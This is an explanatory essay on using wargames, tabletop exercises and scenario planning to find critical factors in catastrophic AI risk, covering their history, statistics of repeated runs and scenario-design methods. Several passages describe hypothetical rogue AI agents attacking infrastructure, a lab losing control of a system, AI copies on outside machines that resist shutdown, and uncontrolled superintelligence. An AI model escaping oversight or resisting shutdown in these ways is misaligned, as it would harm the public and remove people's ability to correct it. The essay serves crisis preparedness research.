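# Scenario exercises for identifying critical factors in catastrophic AI risk

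## What scenario exercises are and what they are asked to find

A scenario exercise is a meeting in which people take roles in an invented situation and decide what to do as it develops. Armed forces have run such exercises for two centuries. Companies and emergency planners also use them, and over the past decade researchers have applied them to advanced AI.

*Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes an AI exercise held in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University. Participants played the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department, other US bodies and China. They received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI lab might have lost control of one of its systems. Later reports added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had reached artificial general intelligence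 (AGI, meaning AI that matches people in most or all fields). The players had to judge how much to believe and what response would be proportionate as the situation changed. One of them, Peter Huang, said of such events, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual."

Exercises of this kind are now common. RAND, a US research organisation, says it has run hundreds of AI simulations (*"Day After" AGI Games*). In June 2024 a US government cyber defence group held one at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, where participants said that an attack on an AI-enabled system would need a different response plan from the usual hack (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms privately work through scenarios for the aftermath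 of a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to study, so organisers use invented ones to look for the conditions and decisions that would determine how a real one ends.

### The formats

In a wargame, players make decisions in an invented conflict or competition and then face the consequences. This wording is close to that of *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. A briefing by CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy, uses the definition from the book *The Art of Wargaming*, which adds that no actual forces take part and that events both shape the players' decisions and follow from them. NATO's wargaming handbook also requires friction, introduced by the game's mechanics, so a game in which every order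 succeeds would not meet its requirements.

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which people in assigned roles respond to an unfolding scenario. It doesn't need an opponent or a winner. *Rehearsing the Future*, an essay on using the format for AI and other large risks, describes role-play under time pressure as its core. The Washington exercise was a tabletop exercise, although its organisers called it a crisis simulation. People across the field use these labels loosely, so whether the players' decisions changed what happened next is a better guide to an exercise than its label. If the organisers wrote every event beforehand, a bad decision has no consequences in the scenario, and nobody can learn from the exercise that it was bad.

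A matrix game replaces most of the rules with argument. A player names an action and says why it should work, other players say why it might fail, and an umpire rules on the result, which then becomes part of the story. *Wargaming for Security Analysis*, an online guide, describes this sequence and recommends it to organisers who want adversarial pressure without building a full game system. Matrix games suit subjects that lack tables of past results, such as AI.

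In scenario planning, analysts write several contrasting futures and an organisation checks its plans against each, without any players. A red team is a group that attacks a plan, an organisation or a system as an adversary would. It can play the enemy in a wargame or work outside one. The British defence ministry treats wargaming and red teaming as separate subjects, and its *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023) refers readers to a separate handbook on each. AI developers often use "red team" more narrowly, for people who try to make a model misbehave.

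These exercises differ from forecasts, which give the likelihood of an event by some date and can be scored once that date has passed. Curi's report contains both. Many industry insiders told Axios they expect a major AI event within six to twelve months, which is a forecast. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company's teams work through a range of scenarios and do not regard them as inevitable, which is how people normally use an exercise. Players in a wargame, a tabletop exercise or a matrix game take the event as given and deal with it. Scenario planners can set out several futures without ranking them, and a red team can report a weakness whether or not anyone is likely to exploit it. Researchers at the Hoover Institution even say that wargames do not predict what will happen in a crisis, but can show why and how an outcome came about.

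In the three played formats, people make the choices, sometimes in ways that nobody had written down, whereas a computer simulation follows decision rules that a programmer wrote in advance and can work through thousands of cases. (Scenario planners and red teams also rely on human judgement, but they don't have to play out the consequences.) *Systems Thinking and Wargaming* (2019) treats a game as a dynamic model based on what the players already believe about how the world works. The game designer Volko Ruhnke sees an advantage in this, because humans tend to be good simulators of other humans. That is plausible when the player's role is a minister or a chief executive, but much less so when it is a superhuman machine. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler concedes that the plans he made while playing the AI were probably all worse than what a real superintelligence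 could devise.

Computer simulation can do more than predict. RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) distinguishes models that predict a system's behaviour from computational experiments that help people reason about a system they do not understand well. Games and models can also be used together. An article in the defence publication War on the Rocks describes a RAND team that had built a game-theoretic model of conflict in space. Before paying for a program to examine thousands of cases, the team had experts play a short manual game to check whether the model matched the way people behave.

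### The parts

The scenario is the starting situation together with the assumptions behind it. For its Day After AGI exercises, RAND picks situations that are both an acute crisis for the United States and a sign of progress toward transformative AI. Roles define who the players are and what they want. In RAND's exercises, the players act as the president's senior security advisers. In Adler's exercise, which had about a dozen participants, one person played the US president, another represented the entire AI safety community, and Adler played the AI.

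A turn is a period of time in the exercise. Each of Adler's turns took 30 minutes to play and covered a few months in the story. The length matters because players cannot react to events within a turn until it is over. An inject is new information or an event that the organisers introduce during play, such as the signs of foreign interference in Washington.

The umpire, who in many exercises is also the facilitator, decides the results of the players' actions. This is called adjudication, and it can rest on rules, dice, judgement or a mixture. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of the AI strategy game Intelligence Rising in Paris. The US team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Anyone who draws a lesson about export controls from that session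 is relying partly on the moderator's view about Taiwan, which may well be right but which the game did not test.

An exercise leaves a record made up of notes, surveys and an after-action report, in which the organisers set out what happened and what they conclude. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that its researchers used standardised note-taking for a set of 26 two-hour games on economic and social disruption, typically with ten to 16 players each. Without standardised notes, comparing one run (a single playing of the exercise from start to finish) with the next depends largely on what the facilitators remember.

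### Critical and unmodelled factors

A critical factor is a condition or decision that would change the outcome if it were different. One candidate is who decision-makers believe is behind an attack. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that players favoured very different and mutually incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. The exercise ended with a recommendation to the president, so it did not test whether different advice would have changed how the attack ended.

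An unmodelled factor is a critical factor that is absent from the analysis or plan under examination. This makes it a relative term: nobody can call a factor unmodelled without saying which model left it out. Take *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), which varies its crisis scenarios along six axes:

- how concentrated access to the capability is
- whether the harm is tangible
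- whether AI has begun to improve itself recursively
- whether a human has to approve the decisive action
- whether anyone intends the outcome
- whether the actor has the authority to use the capability for that purpose

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on societal warfare describes games in which China ran an influence campaign inside the United States. The players concluded that hostile messages worked because the people who received them already distrusted the government and AI firms, not because the messages were convincing. Public distrust is not one of the six axes, so it is a possible unmodelled factor under that scheme.

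However, RAND's scenario had China exploiting grievances about AI job losses and AI safety from the beginning, so the organisers had already written much of the distrust into it. A built-in finding is a result that the scenario or rules made likely before anyone played, and it is often hard to distinguish from a discovery.

### What the organisers want from a game

Elizabeth Bartels, a specialist in game design, sorts research games into four types by purpose in *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis* (RAND, 2020).

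- **System exploration:** the organisers draw out what the players believe about a problem and how its parts connect.
- **Alternative conditions:** players face situations that differ in some chosen respect, and the organisers compare their decisions.
- **Innovation:** the players look for options that nobody has thought of yet.
- **Evaluation:** the organisers judge an existing plan or option against some standard.

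System exploration games are designed to find factors. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game close to this type, built to explore how AGI would affect relations between states. An alternative conditions game comes later, to test whether a suspected factor matters. For instance, two groups might face the same AI cyberattack, with one group told that a person ordered it and the other told that nobody did. An evaluation game can also reveal a missing factor when a plan fails for a reason its writers never listed, but this happens more by luck than by design.

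The wording of the question also matters. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises sponsors that broad questions tend to produce areas for future analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses. Both leave something to check after the game. Schwabe (1994) writes in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* that a good game increases understanding, but that gaming is not a method for solving problems.

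Many AI exercises also serve as training. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists teaching, exploration and analysis as the main uses of wargames, and a single event can serve more than one of them. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge says on its page about the game *Intelligence Rising* that the game is meant to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to the players, teach them lessons from AI governance research, and let researchers study how people like them think about AI.

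These aims conflict. A trainer succeeds if every group learns a lesson the organisers already knew, but a researcher needs the organisers to learn something. If a game first persuades its players that a danger is real, their later alarm is weak evidence of how officials would react without that persuasion. The companies' private exercises may have another purpose, since the planning Curi describes is mainly for educating members of Congress, whose future laws the companies hope to shape.

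War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* reserves the word "analytic" for research games that control their variables, test specific hypotheses, and are run enough times for a statistical test. It reports that most of the self-described analytic games it reviewed lacked adequate statistics, error analysis or control runs. An exploratory game can suggest a factor without meeting that standard, but it would have to meet something like it before anyone could say how much the factor matters.

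### A short history

The Prussian officer Georg von Reisswitz presented Kriegsspiel, the first wargame that an army took up seriously, in 1824, building on his father's work. Two teams moved blocks across a map by written orders, and an umpire controlled what each side could see. Prussia's victory over France in 1871 led other armies to copy the method. By then, some Prussian officers found the rules too cumbersome and preferred to let an experienced umpire decide. The same dispute returned during the Cold War. At RAND in the 1950s, Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier ran political games in which specialists played governments, with few fixed rules. In *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, Shubik and Brewer (1971) argued that such free-form games were unscientific because nobody could replicate them. They also criticized games with rigid rules, which often kept players from exploring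 any branch the designer had left out, and proposed a way to combine the two approaches.

Herman Kahn, also at RAND, worked without players. He wrote out step by step how a nuclear war might begin and develop, and called these accounts "scenarios", a word he borrowed from the film business. Planners at the oil company Shell, including Pierre Wack, adapted the approach to business, and by the early 1970s they were presenting managers with futures that included a sharp rise in the price of oil. The AI exercises descend from both the games with players and the written scenarios. In 2017 Shahar Avin of CSER visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and joined a role-play about the future of AI with three participants. By CSER's account, it "did not end well". Avin went on to develop the game that became Intelligence Rising.

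### Three open questions

How much weight AI exercises deserve depends first on whether they find missing factors. Players might raise something the analysts had overlooked, or they might only repeat what the scenario's writers put in. It also depends on whether exercises show how adversaries adapt. A rival government or a misaligned AI would change its behaviour once it saw the defence, and a script cannot do that, though a person playing the adversary might. The hardest question is whether exercises can anticipate capability jumps, meaning increases in what AI systems can do that are large relative to the time institutions need to plan and respond. Somebody has to decide beforehand what the AI in the game can do, so a jump that nobody expects is unlikely to be in the scenario.

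## How an exercise brings out factors missing from the model

### What one person cannot list

The best-known argument that a game can find what analysis misses comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In a 1987 essay, "The Role of War Games and Exercises", he stated what he called an impossibility theorem: however rigorous a person's analysis, he cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". In the longer extract in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020), he granted that games also hold people's attention, help them memorise things and let them try out policies they would not yet want to propose in earnest. But he thought the theorem, unlike these benefits, gave a reason in principle why ordinary analysis could not reach the same insights.

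An analyst who checks their own list of factors tends to miss the same things twice, because they rely on the same knowledge and habits that produced it. Someone with a different career has different blind spots and may notice what the analyst missed. Holding a seminar or circulating a draft among colleagues would also bring that benefit, but a game adds conflicting aims. An opponent gains from finding what the other side has overlooked and has no reason to mention it beforehand.

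Schelling made this separation part of his definition of a game. A Horse of Peas (2007), a blog about political and military gaming, quotes him as requiring "at least two separate decision centers", neither of which knows the other's plans or has full access to its information. He compared the designer's problem to drawing a picture with a hidden face. The artist can't judge how hard the face is to find, because she can't stop seeing it, so she has to show the picture to somebody else. People who write a crisis plan similarly can't judge how clear their own signals are, because the signals look obvious to them.

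Games may not be as special as Schelling claimed. Conversable Economist points out that even a basic supply-and-demand model makes people consider connections they would otherwise have missed, so a formal structure can surprise even one person working alone. Schelling's theorem also applies to groups, since a dozen players cannot list what would never occur to any of them, so the choice of players matters a great deal.

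### How a missing factor surfaces

Sometimes a player's move depends on something that nobody has provided. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) describes a game in which an aggressive airborne assault early in the scenario needed more suppression of enemy air defences than any US armed service had invested in. But a surprising move can also be an artefact, a result of a defect in the game. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, observes that players take more risks than real commanders because no lives are at stake and nothing follows the last turn. In Cold War games, they often lost amphibious groups by leaving them in exposed positions. So the analyst has to ask whether anyone would make the same move outside the game.

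When players ask for information that nobody has, the request is often easier to interpret. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the players wanted to know which vulnerable infrastructure to unplug first. They fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors, which they found too coarse. They also doubted that the United States could shut down selected robots, vehicles and control systems without shutting down all of them. The scenario's writers had put a shutdown on the agenda, but anyone can check outside the game whether a more detailed list or a way to shut down selected systems exists.

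The players asked who was behind the attack and, later, what the rogue AI wanted. These questions are weaker evidence of a missing factor, because the scenario made them hard to avoid. Its writers had withheld the attacker's identity and specified AI agents "without known motives" that did not communicate.

Disputes over a ruling bring out factors because every ruling contains a claim about cause and effect. The political scientist Garry Brewer, in a 1984 article that A Horse of Peas quotes at length, saw this as a strength of games run by people. Controllers may block a move, but players can challenge both the controllers and the scenario. Suppose an umpire rules that a cloud company cuts off a rogue AI within an hour, and a player who has worked in a data centre objects that customers keep copies in other countries. The group has now identified foreign copies as a factor missing from the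 umpire's mental model.

Not every objection is informative, though. Rubel notes that players habitually "fight the scenario", finding fault with the story or the forces to have an excuse if they lose. An objection that hurts the objector's own side therefore deserves more attention.

Schelling was mainly interested in misread signals. His example was the American blockade of Cuba in 1962, where even the choice between the words "blockade" and "quarantine" was part of the message to Moscow. However long one team debates what such a move would convey, only a separate team can misunderstand it. Exercises can also reveal less dramatic misunderstandings. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state's emergency managers had expected federal help to arrive without being asked for, and learned that they had to request it formally.

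An exercise with a single team can hardly bring out missing factors this way. All the players in Robot Insurgency were on the American side, so Schelling would not have called it a game, and there was no Chinese team to mistake a defensive measure for preparations to attack.

### What kind of knowledge comes out

Rubel borrows a scale from the wargaming scholar John Hanley that sorts problems by what the analyst doesn't know. At the bottom, engineers know every element of the problem. Higher up, chance affects the starting conditions or the results. Above that, the outcome depends on the independent choices of two or more players. At the top is structural indeterminacy, where people understand significant parts of the problem too poorly to frame it in any of the other ways. Hanley regards wargames as a loosely structured tool for loosely structured problems. Rubel concludes that the knowledge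 wargames produce is "indicative", meaning that at best it points to possibilities and to potential links between cause and effect.

Some of his own examples are firmer than that, as he acknowledges. The shortfall in air-defence suppression and the rule on federal aid were facts about the present, which officials could confirm from budgets and regulations. A finding about how an enemy, or an AI, would behave in three years' time cannot be checked this way. When an exercise reveals a missing factor, it is worth asking at once whether it is a fact about the present or a prediction.

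To justify gaming on AGI, RAND's researchers cite Edward Parson's 1996 chapter "What Can You Learn from a Game?" for the view that games suit problems whose important factors nobody yet fully understands. Parson considered four uses of what he called simulation games. According to A Horse of Peas' *Parson* (2007), he found them unsuitable for most experiments, since organisers can rarely control or repeat a complex game. He doubted that they could teach decision-makers the essence of a policy problem, because this presumes that the organisers already know it, and know it better than the decision-makers do. He saw promise in using games to combine technical, political and economic knowledge, but few people had tried this. He found games valuable mostly for creativity and insight.

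For an exercise to have this value, the players need the standing to criticise both its insights and the design that produced them. Parson regarded a sober, critical debriefing as essential, because participants use it to test what happened against their own experience and discuss the options that nobody took. An organiser who spends the last half-hour explaining the intended lesson loses this discussion and probably misses some of the factors absent from the model.

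*Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) helps explain why people would notice more while playing than while talking. Perla and McGrady separate the "presented narrative", which the designers write, from the "constructed narrative", which the players create through their decisions and explanations. A factor the designers never thought of can only enter through the constructed narrative. Perla and McGrady also give a psychological explanation. Unlike readers of a novel, who can suspend disbelief because they never have to act on what they read, players have to act in a role and in front of others, so they treat the situation more like a real one and feel responsible for what follows.

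There is little evidence for this account. The paper cites an experiment in which students took longer to confirm that George Washington was the first president after reading a version of events that put it in doubt, with the caveat that the experiment "doesn't prove much". The account explains why a game changes its players' beliefs, but it also doesn't show whether the new beliefs are true.

Rubel defines wargames more strictly than most AI organisers would like. He does not count an event as a wargame if its only data are what the participants said, and he would give its results less weight. Robot Insurgency produced notes on a discussion, so it does not meet his definition. This may not matter much for finding missing factors, since a player can point out a gap in conversation and someone can check it later. It matters more if the organisers want to claim that the missing factor would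 decide the outcome.

A factor that comes up in an exercise can still be lost afterwards. Perla and McGrady warn that it is hard to record what happened in a game, and why, fully enough for anyone to learn from it later. Rubel worries about findings that the sponsor would rather not hear, which he calls "whispers". During the Japanese navy's game before the battle of Midway in 1942, someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese ones while they were raiding the island. The plan depended on surprise, and the staff did not even order more searches in that area. Rubel recommends that people with no stake in the answer sponsor the game, or at least do the analysis.

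### Levine's objections

The sharpest early criticism of crisis games came from inside RAND. A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) describes how Robert Levine, Schelling and William Jones argued about the games in drafts they circulated by internal mail in 1964. Levine thought the issues were still relevant in 1991 and had the drafts published as *Crisis games 27 years later*.

A Horse of Peas summarises Levine's case against games. He argued that playing out one plausible scenario makes it more real to the participants than the scenarios they did not play, and they come to think of it as probable. Games also combine "ersatz history" (invented events) with "ersatz people" (players who differ from the officials they represent). He believed this bias made games a poor source even of hypotheses, and he expected readers to treat the results as evidence whenever the wording allowed it.

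Schelling's reply at least partly answers the charge about hypotheses. Separate teams produce bargaining, threats, misperception and uncertainty about what the other side has already done, which a single analyst or a cooperating team cannot. But the players are still substitutes, and two groups of Americans may misunderstand each other in ways that have little to do with how the American and Chinese governments would. Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran political games at MIT, gave a partial answer in the same 1984 collection as Brewer's article, which A Horse of Peas also covers. He argued that nobody has a satisfactory model of how governments decide, so a game has to draw on the one experienced professionals have in their heads. On that view, an AI exercise played by students may teach them something but offers little on policy.

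Jones defended the scenarios. He proposed starting a game from the situation in today's newspapers and adding only tomorrow's equipment, which he considered better than some alternatives, such as refighting the last war. RAND's AGI exercises do much the same. They are set 12 to 18 months ahead and keep politics and technology as they are except where the scenario changes them. This works best when the new equipment leaves the rest of the situation unchanged, which is doubtful for AGI.

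Levine seems to have been right about the misuse of results. The smallpox exercise Dark Winter, held in June 2001, assumed that each patient would infect ten others, a rate that Perla and McGrady consider far too high. Former senator Sam Nunn, who had played the president, then told Congress he had "determined from our wargame" that the country was unprepared. That conclusion may have been correct, but it rested on a danger that the game had largely assumed. RAND is more careful in its report on Robot Insurgency, describing the capabilities players wished for as ones that "may be worthy of development", though a hurried reader could still miss the qualification.

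### How many runs it takes

If a factor has probability p of coming up in any one run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it never comes up in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it comes up at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The values of p below are invented for illustration.

| Chance per run (p) | 1 run | 4 runs | 26 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 2% | 8% | 41% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 94% |
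| 30% | 30% | 76% | over 99% |

Robot Insurgency was run four times, and in two of those runs the players discussed how the public would react. Most wargames are run only once, according to Rubel, and an organiser who had held just one of the four runs would have had an even chance of missing the subject.

The same formula gives an upper limit on p, the chance that a factor appears in a given run, when it has not appeared in n runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, the limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, this is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A factor absent from 26 runs could still have about an 11% chance of appearing in each run. After four runs, the limit is 53% (the 3/n approximation gives 75%), so a factor's absence from four runs rules out very little.

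All this assumes that the groups are independent, which is unlikely. A facilitator who finds attribution interesting will probably steer every group towards it. Rubel describes the same effect among players. A military organisation combined results from many games and gave more weight to whatever came up often, but the same senior experts attended one game after another and repeated their views, which gave those views "artificial weight".

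Survey statisticians have a correction for this kind of clustering. If each facilitator leads m runs, and r measures how much more alike two runs by the same facilitator are than two runs by different ones (0 for no more alike, 1 for identical), then n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Take 43 runs, the number that the Intelligence Rising team has reported, and add two invented figures: three facilitators with equal shares, and r = 0.3. Each facilitator leads about 14.3 runs, the denominator comes to 5, and the 43 runs are worth about 9.

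A factor with p = 0.1 has a 99% chance of appearing in 43 independent runs, but only about a 60% chance of appearing in 9. The 60% is somewhat low, because the correction is designed for the precision of averages, not the chance of seeing a factor at least once. If p instead varies between facilitators according to a beta distribution, a standard way to describe a probability that differs from case to case, the same r gives about 79%, still well below the 99% for 43 independent runs.

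With these numbers, extra runs by the same facilitators soon add little. Three facilitators can supply at most 3/r, or ten, effective runs, however often they run the exercise. Sharing the original 43 runs among ten facilitators would raise the effective number to about 22. An organiser who wants to find more missing factors should therefore recruit new facilitators before scheduling more runs.

A shared designer's influence is harder to correct for, because it affects every run and leaves no run without it for comparison. A War on the Rocks essay about language models as players compares this kind of error to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, where a hundred weighings give a very precise wrong answer. A scenario written by one team has the same problem.

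RAND's first political-military games, in the early 1950s, suggest that an exercise's outcome can depend a lot on the team. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts how two RAND divisions built their own versions. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists showed restraint. A reader who knew only one division's games would have formed a firm and possibly mistaken idea of how a crisis goes.

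### Estimating what has not come up yet

Organisers can also estimate how much is still missing from the list. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of factors mentioned exactly once by the total number of mentions, which gives the approximate chance that the next mention will be of a new factor. If many factors were mentioned only once, this suggests that many others were nearly mentioned.

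Suppose ten runs produce 80 mentions, counting each factor at most once per run, and 12 factors come up in only one run. The estimated chance that the next mention is a new factor is then 12/80, or 15%. At eight mentions per run, an eleventh run should add about one new factor. If only two factors had come up in a single run, the estimate would be 2.5%, and it would take about five more runs to find a new one.

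The calculation needs a record of which factors appeared in which run. RAND partly provides this by noting, for several issues, whether they arose in all four runs, in two or in one, although the team made small changes to the scenario along the way. The estimate also depends on how the analyst divides up the notes. RAND treats "who did this?" and "was China involved?" as one issue. An analyst who split such issues throughout would probably count more factors that came up only once, and so estimate that more factors remain to be found.

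Rubel would object to some of this counting, because he advises against attaching significance to how often something happens across games. He gives the example of two games in which several ships of the same new type sink. In one, the umpires assessed the ships' defences carefully, but in the other they sank ships on purpose to give the command staff something to report, so it would be wrong to count both as evidence that the ship is weak. The sums above avoid this mistake because they use frequency only to judge whether the organisers have looked long enough. They don't measure how much a factor matters. The ambush at Midway mattered a great deal but came up as a single question, so it would have scored very low on any count.

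### What more runs cannot reveal

In these calculations, p is the chance that a factor comes up in this exercise, with its scenario, rules and kind of player, not the chance that the factor matters in the world. The two differ because, as Bloomfield pointed out, the designer makes the controlling prediction by choosing the situation before anyone plays. A factor built into the scenario has a p close to 1, whether or not it would decide a real crisis.

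If the design excludes a factor, its p is zero, and the formula gives zero for any number of runs. Perla and McGrady call one common cause "the sanitary fantasy", the assumption that nothing goes wrong and nobody misbehaves. In their example, the designers of a game about the strategic decisions of the Iraq war would include alliances, insurgents and the restoration of public services. They would probably leave out American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, and even a free-thinking enemy team might not raise it, because neither the designers nor the players were willing to imagine it. After a hundred runs, the Good-Turing estimate could be close to zero even though the abuse was still missing from the list.

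## Choosing and building the scenario

The choice of scenario therefore deserves as much scrutiny as anything the players do, and designers have several more systematic ways to choose one than just writing a story.

### Two axes

In two-axis scenario planning, a group lists the forces that could shape the future and picks two that are both very important and very uncertain. The group gives each force two extreme values and combines them to get four futures, which writers turn into stories. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses two such axes. One is whether automated research makes AI capabilities grow rapidly or progress levels off. The other is whether a single actor dominates development or several compete.

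Two axes are easy to remember, but the writer has to fill in everything else, such as whether the public trusts AI firms or whether spies can steal the models. Readers can't easily tell which of these details follow from the axes and which the writer imagined.

RAND's eight AGI futures come from a larger table of the same type. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) crossed two forms of development (one actor leads, or several race closely) with four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development stops. They drafted scenarios from the literature and revised them after testing them in 26 interviews. They looked for futures with high impact rather than high likelihood, and acknowledge that the scenarios may share the blind spots of the interviewees,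 who were mostly AI experts.

Scenario axes are usually causes, and the writer works out the ending, but the second axis used by Pavel and colleagues is an outcome, so the writer has to explain how the world got there. They say the scenarios are designed to demonstrate that centralisation is a crucial determinant of who gains. The table can't demonstrate this, because all four outcomes appear under both centralised and decentralised development. The interviews may support the claim, but an exercise set in one of these futures would have its winner decided in advance.

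### Starting from a plan or an ending

Assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND set out in 1993, starts from an existing plan. The planner lists the assumptions the plan depends on, asks which could fail, and picks signposts, observable events that would show an assumption failing. The method also includes actions to keep an assumption true and hedges in case it fails. A designer can build a scenario around each vulnerable assumption. For example, if a crisis plan assumes that cloud companies will shut down rogue AI agents on request, the scenario could have a large company refuse.

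The method suits evaluation games because it focuses the scenario on the plan's weak points. But it depends on planners noticing their own assumptions, and as Schelling pointed out, a person cannot list the things that would never occur to them.

Pavel and colleagues drew on this method when they analysed their futures. In the one where a coalition of democracies leads, they discuss at least five assumptions:

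- the United States keeps its lead in AI research
- firms adopt AGI quickly enough to keep investment flowing
- a technical lead brings a geopolitical advantage
- allies cooperate, including on denying chips to adversaries
- developers and governments manage misuse and misalignment

They consider it unclear whether the third is true, because a country that follows closely behind might get the same benefits.

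In backcasting, people imagine themselves in a future and describe how the world got there. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in June 2024. Its 12 participants worked in two groups, each with a different description of a flourishing world in 2045. They imagined that they had written a best-selling book about how AI had made that world possible, and a journalist interviewed them about it. After hearing three historical case studies, they revised their accounts.

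Giving participants a single ending leaves them fewer branches to consider and lets them think beyond current trends, but they have to accept the ending first. One group spent much of its morning disputing the scenario's account of an AI tool for direct democracy. Lempert and colleagues suggest that future participants write their own scenarios.

They define backcasting as a method for hopeful futures, and they kept catastrophe out of the workshop. A designer can still apply the same steps to a bad ending, such as a country that has gone a week without electricity or banking. Participants then work out what had to be true the day before, and the month before that. If several groups work separately and all their paths pass through the same step, that step is a good candidate for a critical factor. It remains a candidate because nobody has looked at the paths that pass through the same step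 and end well.

### Combining variables and striking out

Morphological analysis handles more than two variables. The analyst lists the possible values of each, forms every combination, strikes out those that contradict themselves and picks a varied set from the rest. Here is a small example for an exercise about an AI-driven attack on banks:

| Who directs the attack | Where the AI runs | Apparent aim |
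| --- | --- | --- |
| A foreign state | Only on the developer's servers | Money |
| A criminal group | Copies on outside machines | Military advantage |
| No human | | Unclear |

This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. Criminals seeking military advantage can be excluded, because if a state hired them, the state is directing the attack. An undirected AI seeking military advantage can also be excluded. Each exclusion removes two combinations, which leaves 14.

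Two other pairings look odd but should stay. States do steal money, as North Korea's hackers have shown, and an undirected AI might seek money to rent computers. Removing these pairings too would leave ten combinations and might exclude a crisis that nobody had prepared for.

Three of the 14 are enough to include every value in the table:

- a state seeks military advantage with copies on outside machines
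- criminals use the developer's own servers to steal money
- an undirected AI runs on outside machines with no clear aim

The developer can cut off the attackers in the second case but not in the other two, so the players face different choices.

Analysts usually check pairs of values for contradictions, which saves a lot of work in larger tables. Nine yes-or-no variables produce 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of values.

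The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from a table of that size. Its staff listed 25 factors and kept nine that they considered reasonably independent of one another. They checked pairs and triplets of values, grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, and revised these with a panel of 20 outside experts. They published four of their exclusions, which together reduce the 512 combinations to 210. Most of the reduction from 210 to about ten therefore probably came from grouping, which is harder for an outsider to check.

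Three of the published exclusions have problems. One removes every world that has neither automated AI research nor a robust way to align AI with its developer's goals, on the grounds that misalignment matters less when AI is weaker. But the real world had neither at the time. Another was supposed to remove worlds where powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download) are not misused on a large scale. The staff printed the opposite pairing, open models with inadequate guardrails. This is probably an error in the write-up, since one of the finished scenarios is about hackers misusing open models.

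The third exclusion rules out scenarios that combine a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international agreement. The staff's explanation treats a narrow lead as at least a year, but their definition says less than a year. Under the definition, the two conditions can occur together if a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone, so the exclusion removes a case that American officials would very much want to rehearse.

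The UK Government Office for Science used a similar procedure. According to its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the original set of scenarios began with five uncertainties, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the implausible ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. The scenarios assume no intervention by the UK government, so that officials can test policies against them. This is sensible, because a scenario that already includes a policy can't show what that policy adds. The vote is a weaker part of the method, because a combination that most experts find strange will probably lose.

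Canada's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, took about 30 participants through five scenarios in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the selection. Five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three patterns of competition gave 30 combinations. The organisers favoured extreme cases that governments had neglected:

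- AI progress stalls and people can control the systems
- AI becomes very capable but stays short of AGI, with mostly reliable control
- two or more actors each control a superintelligence
- one actor controls the only superintelligence
- nobody can control the superintelligence that someone has built

Cass-Beggs and da Mota think human control of a superintelligence is highly unlikely, but they included it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. They paired the weaker systems with good control, partly because control seems more feasible at that level. As a result, no scenario centres on uncontrolled AI weaker than superintelligence, although the second mentions the risk. That omission could easily exclude a crisis like the one in the Washington exercise, where a lab may have lost control of one of its systems.

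### Writing the story of a policy

A scenario can also test a single policy proposal. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, asks people who propose a policy to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every actor has already done what best serves its interests. For example, if a treaty partner would gain by cheating, the story has to address that.

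The group found a gap in its own plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While writing this down, the group realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story and changed its current policy priorities. So writing a scenario can reveal a missing factor even without players, at least when the writers are willing to accept what the story implies.

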